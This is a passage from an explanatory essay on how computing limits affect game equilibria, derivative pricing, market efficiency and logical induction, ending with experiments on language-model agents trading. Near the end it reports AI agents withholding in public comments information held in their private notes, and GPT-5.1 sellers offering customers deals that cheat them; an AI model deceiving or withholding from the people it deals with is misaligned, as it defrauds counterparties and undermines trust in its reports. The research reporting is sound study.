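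The appeal to the long run is also weak, because the game may end first. Budinich and Fortnow show that even in a game that lasts forever, a limited supply of random coin tosses is enough for an approximate equilibrium if later payoffs count for less. For example, if each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, everything after the first 10,000 rounds makes up less than 0.005% of the total. An agent with 10,000 secret coin tosses would therefore lose very little to an opponent that predicted it perfectly from then on.

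Unequal computing power can make up for a lack of randomness. Budinich and Fortnow consider an n-round game in which one player has only about log n random bits and the opponent's computing time is limited to some fixed power of n. Under plausible assumptions, an approximate equilibrium still exists if the player with few random bits can compute for longer than the opponent. That player uses the extra time to run a pseudorandom generator whose output the opponent is too slow to predict. The advantage in computing power helps produce an equilibrium here for a reason unrelated to common factors.

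According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, players with unlimited computing power need a number of random bits proportional to the number of rounds in any repeated zero-sum game that requires mixed strategies. But if every player in a game has some equilibrium that gives it a higher payoff than the others could limit it to, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the total number of random bits doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Agents that can gain from trading with each other may therefore need far less randomness than agents that only bet against each other.

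Li and Deng also answer the objection that real agents learn and adapt. They consider a machine that commits to a sequence a good abstraction of a language model, because the model's weights do not change while it is in use. However, a model with fixed weights still reads the moves played so far and can respond to them, so its sequence of moves can vary even though its rule for choosing them is fixed. Li and Deng themselves note that their framework does not represent agents that adapt to what they observe.

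Even a program that ignores its opponent, and chooses each coin based only on its own last 100 choices, can have a loop of 2¹⁰⁰ moves. At a million rounds per second, one loop would take about 40 million billion years. An average over complete loops is therefore a poor guide to how such a program would do in practice.

### When randomising has a price

Computing limits can prevent equilibrium in a more natural way if randomising uses resources. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass let each player choose a program, and the player's payoff depends on both the outcome and the program's complexity, which might be its running time, memory use or length.

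Their example is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 deducted from a player's payoff for a fixed choice and 2 for a random choice. If a player randomises, some fixed choice does at least as well against the opponent's strategy before the deduction and has a smaller deduction, so the player should switch to it. Neither player can therefore randomise in equilibrium. Fixed choices aren't an equilibrium either, because any fixed choice loses to another, so the game has no equilibrium.

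This instability is usually small if randomising costs little. When the opponent plays all three moves equally often, every choice breaks even, so a player that randomises could gain only by saving the cost of randomising. If that cost were one cent, neither player could gain more than a cent by changing strategy. The gain of 1/2 that Li and Deng find for equal periods is much larger, at half the prize in every round, and it does not shrink as computation gets cheaper.

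An exact equilibrium can fail to exist even if players can do a lot of computation without penalty. In another version of Halpern and Pass's game, the first 10,000 steps don't reduce a player's payoff. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can give each move only a probability of the form m/2ᵀ, so it can't play each move with probability exactly 1/3. It can get extremely close by tossing the coin twice, playing a different move for each of three of the four possible results, and trying again after the fourth. If it runs out of penalty-free steps, it plays rock. This is so unlikely that the result is an equilibrium for all practical purposes.

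*On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) shows that a fixed time limit can cause a much larger failure. Two players each have T steps and must play matching pennies. They then use their remaining steps to print characters, and whoever prints more gets a bonus of 1. Generating a random bit takes at least one step. A player that randomises could instead build the best fixed move into its program, which would do at least as well at matching pennies and save a step for printing. Whatever programs the players choose, one of them can gain at least 1 by switching to another.

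Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium assumes that if several strategies are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is no longer true when mixing uses up resources, even if there are only finitely many programs to choose from.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising does not lower a player's payoff, the players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs, and the game has finitely many types of private information and computable payoffs. Running a program may still lower the player's payoff. The result also covers Li and Deng's agents if they can choose their loops secretly and at random, since only finitely many loops have a given length.

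Equilibrium can also fail to exist because players always gain from more computing power. Halpern and colleagues describe a contest in which two players try to solve as many puzzles as they can from a list of increasing difficulty. Brute force takes about n steps for the easiest puzzle, n² for the next, n³ for the one after that, and so on. Each player may use any program that runs in polynomial time. If exponentially strong one-way functions exist, a player can always solve more puzzles by switching to a program whose running time is a higher power of n, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium. The 2019 version of the paper, *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players*, adds that an approximate equilibrium always exists if the players may use any program. The lack of equilibrium therefore depends partly on the polynomial-time limit, which sets no highest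 power of n.

Reducing payoffs for time spent computing can end this kind of arms race. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009), a player's payoff is multiplied by 1 − δ with each step it computes, and a player with a faster computer has a smaller δ. A calculation of a million steps reduces the payoff by 63% if δ is one millionth, but by only 0.0001% if δ is one trillionth. Unlike the length of a loop, the difference in δ between players is a measure of unequal computing power that one could estimate for real machines.

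Fortnow and Santhanam prove that every two-player game in their model has an equilibrium, in a sense they define, if the payoffs are bounded and computable. This includes the game where whoever names the larger integer wins, which has no equilibrium in standard theory because there is always a larger integer. In their equilibrium, both players take so long to write down enormous numbers that the prize is worth almost nothing by the time they finish. An equilibrium can therefore involve a lot of wasteful activity, which is another reason not to equate it with a quiet market.

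The games without an equilibrium in this line of work also give players no option to refuse. If both sides had to agree to a contest, and refusing carried no greater penalty than taking part, both refusing would again be an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass give one example with such an option. A tennis player uses a pseudorandom generator to choose where to serve, and the receiver can either guess where the ball will go or decline to guess. Declining carries no penalty, while the penalty for even a weak attempt at prediction exceeds its likely gain, so in equilibrium the receiver never guesses.

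## Assets whose value is hard to compute

Li and Deng's agents know what every outcome pays and only have to predict each other. In real markets, the asset itself can be harder to value. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives an extreme example. A seller multiplies two large primes and writes the 1,000-digit product into a contract. The contract pays if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of a factor of the product. The seller knows the factors and can estimate the contract's value. A buyer who can't factor the product can't estimate it, even though the buyer can read every term.

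Nobody sells such contracts, but Arora and colleagues argue that a similar problem affects collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are claims on the payments from a pool of many loans. In their model, an ordinary buyer can run only polynomial-time algorithms, while an unlimited buyer can also run exponential-time ones.

### How a seller can hide bad loans

The seller has loans in N classes, where a class might be mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each loan in a good class has an independent 1/2 chance of paying, while every loan in a bad class defaults. Economists call bad assets like these lemons, after George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but the buyers know only that the number of lemons is between 0 and 2n.

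The seller packages the loans into M derivatives, each with D loans from different classes. The simplest kind, a binary CDO, pays a fixed amount unless the number of defaults passes a threshold. Pooling should protect buyers, because a few lemons scattered at random hardly affect a large pool.

Suppose a derivative contains 10,000 loans and pays unless more than 5,150 default. If all the loans are good, about 5,000 default, with a standard deviation of 50, so the derivative fails about 0.1% of the time. If the seller includes 300 lemons, which always default, the expected number of defaults rises to 300 + 4,850 = 5,150, and the derivative fails about half the time. With 600 lemons, it almost always fails. The seller therefore needs to tamper with only 3% to 6% of the loans, and this share shrinks as pools get larger, because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number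 of loans.

The seller therefore picks m of the derivatives and concentrates lemons in them. Arora and colleagues call this a booby trap. The other derivatives contain slightly fewer lemons than buyers expect, but the whole portfolio is worth less.

The buyers can see which classes each derivative draws on, so they could draw a dot for each derivative and each class, and a line wherever a derivative includes a loan from a class. If the seller packaged the loans honestly, the lines are random. A booby trap is a group of derivatives and a group of classes with unusually many lines between them, which computer scientists call a planted dense subgraph.

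A buyer with unlimited computing power can check every possible set of lemon classes for a suspicious concentration. An honest portfolio would almost never contain one by chance, so this buyer can safely refuse any portfolio that does. An ordinary buyer cannot feasibly do this search, because even 1,000 classes with 100 lemons among them give about 10¹⁴⁰ sets to check.

### What the trap costs

Arora and colleagues measure the damage by the *lemon cost*. This is the expected payout of the seller's products with no lemons, minus their expected payout with 2n lemon classes that the seller has arranged as badly as possible for the buyers. If the seller sells the loans directly, the lemon cost is n, because each good class pays 1/2 on average.

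| Product | Lemon cost, unlimited buyers | Lemon cost, polynomial-time buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans sold directly | n | n |
| Binary CDOs | n × N/(M√D) | n × √(N/M) |
| Tranched CDOs | n × N/(MD) | n × √(N/(MD)) |
| Binary CDO² | about 0 | about N/4 |
| Tranched CDO² | about 0 | n × √(N/(MD)) |

These are approximate sizes for very large portfolios in which N is much larger than M but much smaller than M√D. (The CDO² results use slightly different proportions.) Derivatives reduce the lemon cost for buyers with unlimited computing power, as economists had expected, but binary CDOs raise it above n for polynomial-time buyers. The loss can exceed the value of the missing loans because, once defaults pass a threshold, a derivative stops paying out even on its good loans.

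A tranched CDO divides the payments into a junior part, which takes the first losses, and a senior part, which the seller offers to buyers. The senior part loses value gradually, so its lemon cost never exceeds n. A CDO² is a CDO made of other CDOs. In the binary version, the outer CDO fails if too many inner ones do. The seller sets this failure threshold halfway between the number of failures expected with a trap and the number expected without one. The outer CDO then almost always pays if there is no trap and almost never pays if there is one. Its full payout is N/4, so the limited buyer can lose nearly everything.

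The table leaves out constants that, for binary CDOs, limit the claim that derivatives make the lemon problem worse to enormous portfolios. The number of derivatives a seller can trap without being detected falls with the square of the number of lemons in each. With a threshold three standard deviations above the average, each trapped derivative needs about 3√D lemons. If we apply the paper's detection limit with no further constants, the best trap costs buyers only about 1/35 of n√(N/M). This exceeds n only if there are more than 1,200 loan classes per derivative, and honest packaging then stays cheap only if each derivative contains over a million loans.

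Limited buyers need not lose money on average, because they can offer less. Arora and colleagues show how this affects a sale by adapting a model by the economist Peter DeMarzo. The seller values a dollar of future payments at 90 cents, so both sides can gain from a sale. To show confidence in the product, he keeps part of it. If f is the product's expected payout and f₀ is the lowest payout it could have, he sells a share of

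(f/f₀)⁻¹⁰.

In the example, 10% of the classes are lemons, though the share could have been anywhere from zero to 20%. The seller's loss is relative to a sale in which buyers know everything he knows.

| Product | Share sold | Seller's loss, as a percentage of the portfolio's value without lemons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans sold directly | 31% | 6.2% |
| One tranched CDO | 100% of the senior part | 1% |
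| Many binary CDOs, unlimited buyers | 88% | 2.3% |
| Many binary CDOs, polynomial-time buyers | 6% | 8.5% |
| Nothing | 0% | 9% |

For the two rows with many CDOs, Arora and colleagues assume the range of possible derivative values rather than calculating it. Buyers with unlimited computing power can narrow the range to 75–76% of what the portfolio would be worth without lemons, while buyers with limited computing power have to allow for 60–80%. The exact losses therefore mean little, but the mechanism is convincing. Even an honest seller cannot prove that there is no trap, so the buyers' lack of computing power prevents a sale that would have benefited both sides, rather than creating speculative trade.

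### Whether the pattern is still hard to find

All this assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a trapped portfolio from an honestly built one. Nobody has proved this, so the evidence comes from failed attempts to find such an algorithm and from related problems.

The best-known related problem is planted clique, which is to find a hidden group of k points that are all connected to each other, among n points where every other pair is connected with probability 1/2. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, report that exhaustive search can find the group once k is slightly above 2 log₂ n, but that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for groups much smaller than √n. With a million points, these two sizes are about 40 and 1,000. Their algorithms find somewhat smaller groups than earlier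 ones, but the size still grows with √n.

Arora and colleagues need a different assumption because their hidden groups are larger than this square-root limit but only slightly denser than the rest of the graph. Much of the evidence for such cases concerns *low-degree tests*, which add up simple features of a graph such as its number of triangles. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) reviews the densities at which these tests fail for hidden groups both above and below √n.

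Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, constructed counterexamples to a standard general version of the idea that if low-degree tests fail, every polynomial-time algorithm will fail. Many researchers had reasoned this way, and the low-degree method has still correctly predicted the thresholds for many natural problems, including planted clique and planted dense subgraph, according to *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026).

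In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3SAT requires exponential time. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). For 10,000 variables, ignoring constants, this divides the exponent by about 3, which still leaves far too many steps for any computer. The result doesn't give a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT or for finding planted subgraphs, so it doesn't break Arora and colleagues' assumption.

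It does give a reason to be less confident in such assumptions, since many theorists had relied on the hypothesis. Aaronson also reports that an Anthropic model found algorithms that beat generations-old records on two other well-studied problems. The assumption about hidden subgraphs probably still holds, but it is less safe than it looked in 2012.

### Derivatives that resist tampering

A refund rule, like the lemon laws for cars, might not deter cheating. In their slides for a talk, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora and colleagues say that buyers seem to have no way to prove in court that the seller cheated. Even after the loans have defaulted, the proof would require solving a similar dense-subgraph problem. They suggest replacing the simple count of defaults with a tree of majority votes. A seller would then need many more lemons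 to change the result, which would make the pattern denser and easier to find.

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman 2019) gives a simpler solution, first published in 2011. The seller has to use a fixed plan for which positions go into which derivatives. He may still assign his loans to the positions however he likes, but the plan keeps him from concentrating the lemons. The buyer only has to check that the seller followed the plan. This works because one can construct a graph with no dense subgraph, even though checking whether someone else's graph has one may be infeasible.

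The plan is an *expander graph*, in which any small set of loans touches many different derivatives. Suppose each loan counts towards 20 derivatives, and any small set of s loans touches at least 19s derivatives. If the seller places s lemons, they have 20s links to at least 19s different derivatives. That leaves at most s links that can add a second or later lemon to a derivative, so at least 18s derivatives contain exactly one lemon, wherever the seller puts them.

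Zuckerman proves that in this example, careful placement can change the total value of any tranche by at most 10% of the figure one would get by assuming that every lemon did its full damage. The result holds when loans depend on common factors, such as the state of the economy, but it requires each loan to be in relatively few derivatives. It doesn't remove the cost of having lemons.

A regulator could require such a plan, but a seller might also adopt it voluntarily to attract buyers. The plan is useful for agents with unequal computing power because the weaker agent only has to do a simple check. Choosing the packaging by a hash of the current time would be less safe, since the seller could try many times and keep the most profitable one.

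### Investors who can trade only simple securities

A security can be too complicated for an investor even if nobody has hidden anything in it. *Financial Complexity and Trade* (Galanis, 2018) limits the complexity of investors' strategies. Investors can buy or sell a security that pays 1 in a single state, but cannot combine several such securities into a larger trade. Galanis assumes that they could gain from trade without this limit, and asks whether they would still trade with it.

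Complexity alone doesn't stop investors from trading if they have smooth preferences, which include ordinary expected utility. Suppose two such investors each have the same wealth in every state but assign different probabilities to the states. Both would expect to gain from a small enough bet on a state they disagree about, though they may miss some of the gains from trade.

Trade can stop completely if the investors are more cautious. In Galanis's example, each investor considers a range of probability distributions and judges a trade by the worst of them.

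| State | First investor's probabilities | Second investor's probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Both investors would want a bet on a single state only if its price were below every probability that one of them considers and above every probability that the other considers. Their ranges of probabilities touch or overlap in all three states, so no such price exists. Yet both would accept a more complex trade in which the first investor receives −3.2, 2.5 and −0.5 in the three states, because the worst expected gain is 0.16 for the first investor and 0.11 for the second.

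Galanis suggests this could explain why the market for asset-backed commercial paper froze in 2007. The freeze came just after the bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from funds that traded the paper, which showed investors that it was hard to value. But investors who feared buying bad assets they couldn't identify would also have stopped buying, so the episode is weak evidence for either explanation.

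### Efficient for whom?

Economists call a market efficient if prices already reflect all available information, so that nobody can use that information to make predictable profits. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2018), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, argue that this definition is incomplete unless it states what resources traders have. Their model limits traders' memory. A memory-m strategy uses only the last m price changes to decide whether to buy, sell or do nothing. It scores 1 if it predicts the direction of the next change correctly and −1 if it predicts wrongly. A market is efficient with respect to memory m if no memory-m strategy has a positive expected score.

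A market can be efficient for one trader and profitable for another who remembers just one more price change. Suppose the first three price changes are independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1, the fourth is their product, and the pattern then repeats with new tosses. A trader who remembers only the last two changes can't predict the next one better than chance. A trader who remembers the last three can multiply them together and bet on the result. This strategy wins on every fourth change and breaks even on average on the others. The same construction works for any memory length.

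Weaker traders can also create opportunities for stronger ones. Hasanhodzic and colleagues construct a market with two similar stretches that end in opposite ways. Even a high-memory trader cannot tell which stretch it is in when it has to predict the ending. In the model, a correct bet moves the next price change one unit closer to zero. A low-memory trader sees a chance to profit in only one of the stretches, and its trading there reduces a price change from 30 to 29. The high-memory trader can use this difference to tell the stretches apart and predict the ending.

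The high-memory trader's score rises from 2 to 4 in each repetition of the pattern, while no low-memory strategy can score more than 1. If another high-memory trader had gone first, it would have traded in both stretches and reduced both changes to 29. The stretches would still have looked the same, and the score would have stayed at 2.

These profits don't contradict the no-trade theorem, because no one in the model chooses to take the other side of the trades. The initial price pattern is given, and the traders act one after another.

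Maymin (2009), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, makes the bolder claim that markets with long price histories are inefficient unless P = NP. A trader who can buy, sell or do nothing on each of n days has 3ⁿ possible records, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 days. It is easy to check whether a given strategy would have made money, but the number to search grows exponentially with n. However, a search can be hard even when there is nothing to find. If price changes are independent coin tosses, the market is efficient whether or not P = NP.

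*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) classifies traders by the kind of machine they use. Suppose a market produces a long random string of ups and downs and then repeats it backwards. A machine that can store the whole string predicts the second half perfectly. If the string is too long for a finite automaton to store in its states, both halves look random to it.

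Weinberger also proves that the order-routing systems of major brokers can create problems as hard as any that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and concludes that markets are normally efficient relative to their participants' computing power. However, the proof concerns the hardest cases, so it is little evidence of how predictable prices are on an ordinary day.

### A market that has to take every bet

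In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used a similar definition of efficiency to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. In their theory, logical induction, the probability of a claim is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. Each day, a theorem prover publishes new proofs, a market maker sets prices, and traders place orders. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, and their orders must depend continuously on prices.

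A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every outcome that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit them. An efficient trader with limited losses may still make a limited profit.

Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to compute such prices:

1. List all the efficient traders and limit how much each can lose.
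2. Combine them into one large trader, giving those further down the list less weight so that the total possible loss stays finite.
3. Each day, look for prices at which the combined trader buys only tickets that cost 1 and sells only tickets that cost 0. It can't profit from either.

Such prices exist because the combined trader's orders vary continuously with prices. A rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell must therefore leave some set of prices unchanged. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough to keep the combined trader's total profit limited.

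If no efficient trader can predict the remote digits of π, the price of a ticket on one of those digits being 7 approaches 0.10 as the market moves to later digits. The price is then a reasonable probability for a claim whose truth is already determined, which is impossible in Aumann's model. However, finding the prices takes far more computation than any individual trader uses.

The guarantee doesn't cover traders with more computing power. If the market offers tickets on a new pseudorandom bit each day, their prices should approach 0.50. A trader that can compute the bits gains about 0.50 on every ticket, so its profits grow without limit.

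It can do this because the market maker must accept every order at the posted price. The seller in the earlier hard-bit example, by contrast, could ask for more than 0.50 or refuse to sell. But logical induction is meant to produce probabilities, and refusing a bet does not produce one.

### Who pays for the computation

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that no market can be perfectly efficient if information is costly. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would then have no way to reflect it. In their model, random changes in supply keep prices from revealing everything that informed traders know, so those traders earn just enough to cover the cost of their information.

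The same argument applies to computation, so prices must stay far enough from the exact values for computation to pay for itself.

As in the hard-bit example, traders who spend a total of K on computing can recover it only if the other traders lose at least K. Unless those other traders misjudge their trades, trading must be worth at least K to them in some other way, such as insurance or quick access to cash.

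This limits how much traders can spend on computation. Suppose people who want insurance are willing to lose $10,000 a day to better informed traders, and a useful set of calculations costs $500. If the traders who run the calculations split the money equally, up to 20 of them can cover their costs. If the insurance buyers leave, no trader can recover the $500.

Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, argue that cheap AI will make markets more efficient by reducing the cost of finding good trading strategies. Their argument is conceptual and uses no data. In the example, if the cost fell from $500 to $50 for everyone, the same $10,000 could pay for ten times as much computation, and prices would probably become more accurate. If it fell for only one trader, that trader could keep much of the saving as profit and stay in the market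 after its competitors could no longer cover their costs.

The funding can also come from someone who wants the prices themselves. For example, a company that needs a forecast could fund a market maker that accepts every bet, as the one in logical induction does. The market maker would lose money to traders with more computing power, so the company would in effect be paying them for their calculations.

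## What has been observed when AI agents trade

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the market maker in logical induction to take every bet. Experiments can test whether real AI agents take bets they should refuse.

A fairly easy direct test would give two copies of one model different reasoning budgets, say 500 and 50,000 tokens, and offer them a bet against each other on the answer to a long calculation. One copy's winnings would be the other's losses, so there would be no gains from trade. Both would know that their budgets might differ, and either could decline without penalty. The no-trade theorem predicts that they would almost never bet. The experimenter would record how often both accepted, which copy lost money, and whether larger budgets made losing bets rarer. Testing pairs with equal budgets would also check Li and Deng's claim that equality encourages trade.

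Using copies of the same model matters because two different models might bet just because their priors differ, which the no-trade theorem allows. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) likewise treats copies of a base model that receive different contexts as agents with a common prior, but allows different models to hold any beliefs.

No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions. Several meet some of them, and they test separate parts of the reasoning the theorem requires.

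### Ignoring what acceptance reveals

People often fail to ask why the other side wants to trade. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reviews an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which a buyer bids for a company. Only the seller knows the company's value, which is 50% higher for the buyer. In one version, the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 1.50 to 6.00.

A buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals expects an average company, worth 3.75 to the seller and about 5.63 to her. She would therefore bid 3.56 and expect to gain about 2.06 per purchase. But the seller accepts 3.56 only if the company is worth less than that to him. The companies she buys are worth about 3.80 to her on average, so she gains only 0.23. Once she accounts for this, her best bid is 3.00. Holt and Sherman's subjects bid even more than 3.56.

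This isn't a pure bet, because the company is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. If it were worth the same to both, the no-trade theorem would apply and the buyer should not bid above 1.50. A buyer who made the same mistake would then bid about 2.63 and lose an average of 0.56 per purchase.

Language models make a similar mistake in auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) had them bid for a prize worth the same to everyone, with each bidder having only an estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, so a sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. The models didn't lower their bids enough, and winners lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven, which economists call the winner's curse. The losses go to the auctioneer rather than to another bidder, but the same error would make a speculative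 bet look attractive.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 in markets like car repair, where the seller knows which service the customer needs and the customer doesn't. Sellers regularly offered deals that would lose customers money on average, and many of the markets broke down. When the agents met repeatedly, sellers cut their prices and customers came back. But customers looked mainly at price rather than at which service gave the seller a reason to cheat, so widespread fraud went unpunished.

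A stronger agent can profit from such mistakes only if it uses its advantage. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained with each other while one side knew more. The uninformed side benefited from its ignorance, the opposite of what game theory predicts.

### Failing to refuse

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models turn down offers when they should. Five models bargained over 600 products in every combination of buyer and seller, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent knew the highest price it could pay or the lowest it could accept. For 200 of the products, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than walking away.

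Buyers accepted a losing price in at most 0.4% of these cases. Sellers usually refused too, but two of them sold at a loss much more often when the buyer was OpenAI's reasoning model o3. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Their averages over all five buyers were 2.3% and 1.9%, exactly a fifth of their rates with o3, so all their losing sales were to o3.

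These sellers only had to compare the offer with their own minimum, as their instructions told them to do before every decision. They didn't need to infer anything about o3. A language model under pressure from a skilled negotiator may not keep running even a program as simple as "always refuse". Lack of reasoning doesn't fully explain the failures, since DeepSeek-V3, which also isn't a reasoning model, sold to o3 at a loss in at most 3% of cases.

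### A prediction market with a common prior

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) comes closest to giving the agents a common prior, different information and a free choice not to trade. Three agents take turns to buy, sell or hold a contract whose payoff depends on three signals, each Yes or No with equal probability. The prompt explains what each agent will learn and when the contract pays. Eight of the twelve teams each consist of three copies of one model.

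| Version | The contract pays if | Each agent sees | Actual signals | Median final probability of the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | at least two signals are Yes | one signal | all Yes | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three are Yes | one signal | two Yes, one No | almost 1 |
| Hard | all three are Yes | one signal | all Yes | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two are Yes | two signals | all Yes | 0.50 |

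The very hard version requires an inference from inaction. Suppose the price opens at 0.50 and each agent cares only about its current trade.

1. The first agent sees two Yes signals. The contract pays only if the signal it can't see is No, so 0.50 is the right price and it holds.
2. The second agent also sees two Yes signals. The first agent's decision tells it nothing useful, so it holds too.
3. The third agent sees two Yes signals as well, but it can now work out the last one. If that signal were No, the second agent would have seen one Yes and one No. It would have known that its missing signal was Yes, since the first agent would have sold after seeing two Nos. The second agent would then have bought. It didn't, so all three signals are Yes and the contract is worthless.

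If the third agent misses this, the final price is 0.50. The agent with two programs makes the same kind of mistake when it ignores a timeout.

The agents had a reason to trade that the no-trade theorem excludes, because they traded with an automatic market maker that was prepared to lose money. With Galanis's settings, the agents' combined profit in pounds is

100 × ln(final price of the winning side / its opening price).

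If the price of the winning side rises from 0.50 to 1, the agents together gain about £69 from the market maker. If the price ends where it began, the agents' gains and losses cancel out. If it falls from 0.50 to 0.05, the agents together lose £230 to the market maker.

More capable models earned more, but an agent's profit fell as the average capability of its group rose. Capability mainly prevented the worst markets, in which the price ended up close to certainty on the wrong answer. In April 2026, Galanis added teams of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest, where their prices tended to finish near 0.50 instead of near certainty on the wrong answer. Those prices are no more useful as forecasts, but they reflect much better trading decisions, because an agent that can't work out the answer should leave the price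 alone.

Letting the agents post public comments didn't improve the final prices. In 99% of markets, the agents on average withheld information that appeared in their private notes. The agreement protocols assume honest announcements, which these agents did not reliably make, even though several were copies of each other.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) supports the earlier assumption that copies of one model make similar mistakes. It ran markets with ten agents, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B, and found that they failed together on hard questions and succeeded together on easy ones. A fixed rule decided when the agents traded, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have refused to trade.

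### Whether more reasoning helps

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison of reasoning budgets in a market. In *Machine Spirits*, they switched reasoning on and off in a single model, Qwen3-14B, and it did worse with reasoning on.

Six agents repeatedly forecast the price of an asset that pays an average dividend of 3 per period, when the interest rate is 5%. These figures imply a value of 3/0.05 = 60. The market price is

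(average forecast + 3)/1.05,

so if everyone expects a price of 100, the price is about 98. Optimistic forecasts therefore nearly come true. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods.

Qwen3-14B produced bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 runs without it. Reasoning seems to have made the model better at fitting curves to past prices, but not at working out where the prices would end. When the researchers told the version without reasoning to consider quadratic or exponential trends, it produced bubbles in 52% of runs. Human players had produced them in five of six markets. Stronger models such as Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 throughout, so greater ability doesn't always lead to more bubbles.

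Galanis describes an earlier experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), in which language models also kept prices near the asset's value in markets where people create bubbles.

A bubble in this experiment doesn't show that agents would accept losing bets. The experimenter pays each agent for accurate forecasts, and none of the money comes from the other agents. During a bubble, a high price forecast can be accurate.

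This also applies to the mixed markets, in which one stronger model joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash learned to predict the others and earned an average of 536 points per period, while the Qwen agents earned 388. But GPT-5 Mini earned only 320, while the Qwen agents in its market earned 406.

Reasoning helps more clearly when the problem is a calculation. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small models the estimated chance of winning an auction at each possible bid and asked them to choose one. Five of the six models recovered 91–100% of an exact calculator's lead over a model that did no reasoning, provided they could finish within 4,096 tokens. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the value of their bids. The models already had the estimates, so they didn't have to interpret anyone's behaviour.

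The length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to its quality when comparing models. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bluffing and bidding, one of the two best models wrote about 1,500 tokens per call and the other about 80. Weaker models overbid, while simple hand-written programs avoided this with a few fixed rules. A small agent may therefore protect itself better by following a rule, such as a maximum bid, than by thinking longer.

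None of these experiments varies the reasoning budget in a bet between two agents. It is still unknown whether more reasoning would reduce losing bets, and the Qwen3-14B result is a good reason not to assume it would.

### When both sides can gain

Much of the evidence on unequal agents comes from markets in which people want to exchange goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of the four versions of the market. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

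Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold the same one for $35.

Such gaps show how agents split the gains from trade. If the ruby's owner would have accepted $20 for it, both sales left the owner better off, and Haiku's weaker bargaining gave $30 of the gains to the buyer. A speculative bet has no gains to divide, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether Opus and Haiku would bet against each other.

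The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals made by the two models almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Not every deal created gains, since one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

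Bergemann and colleagues found larger differences between models when trade could benefit both sides. As a buyer, o3 kept 47% of the gains and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 24%. Flash conceded quickly, but more of its negotiations than o3's ended without a deal.

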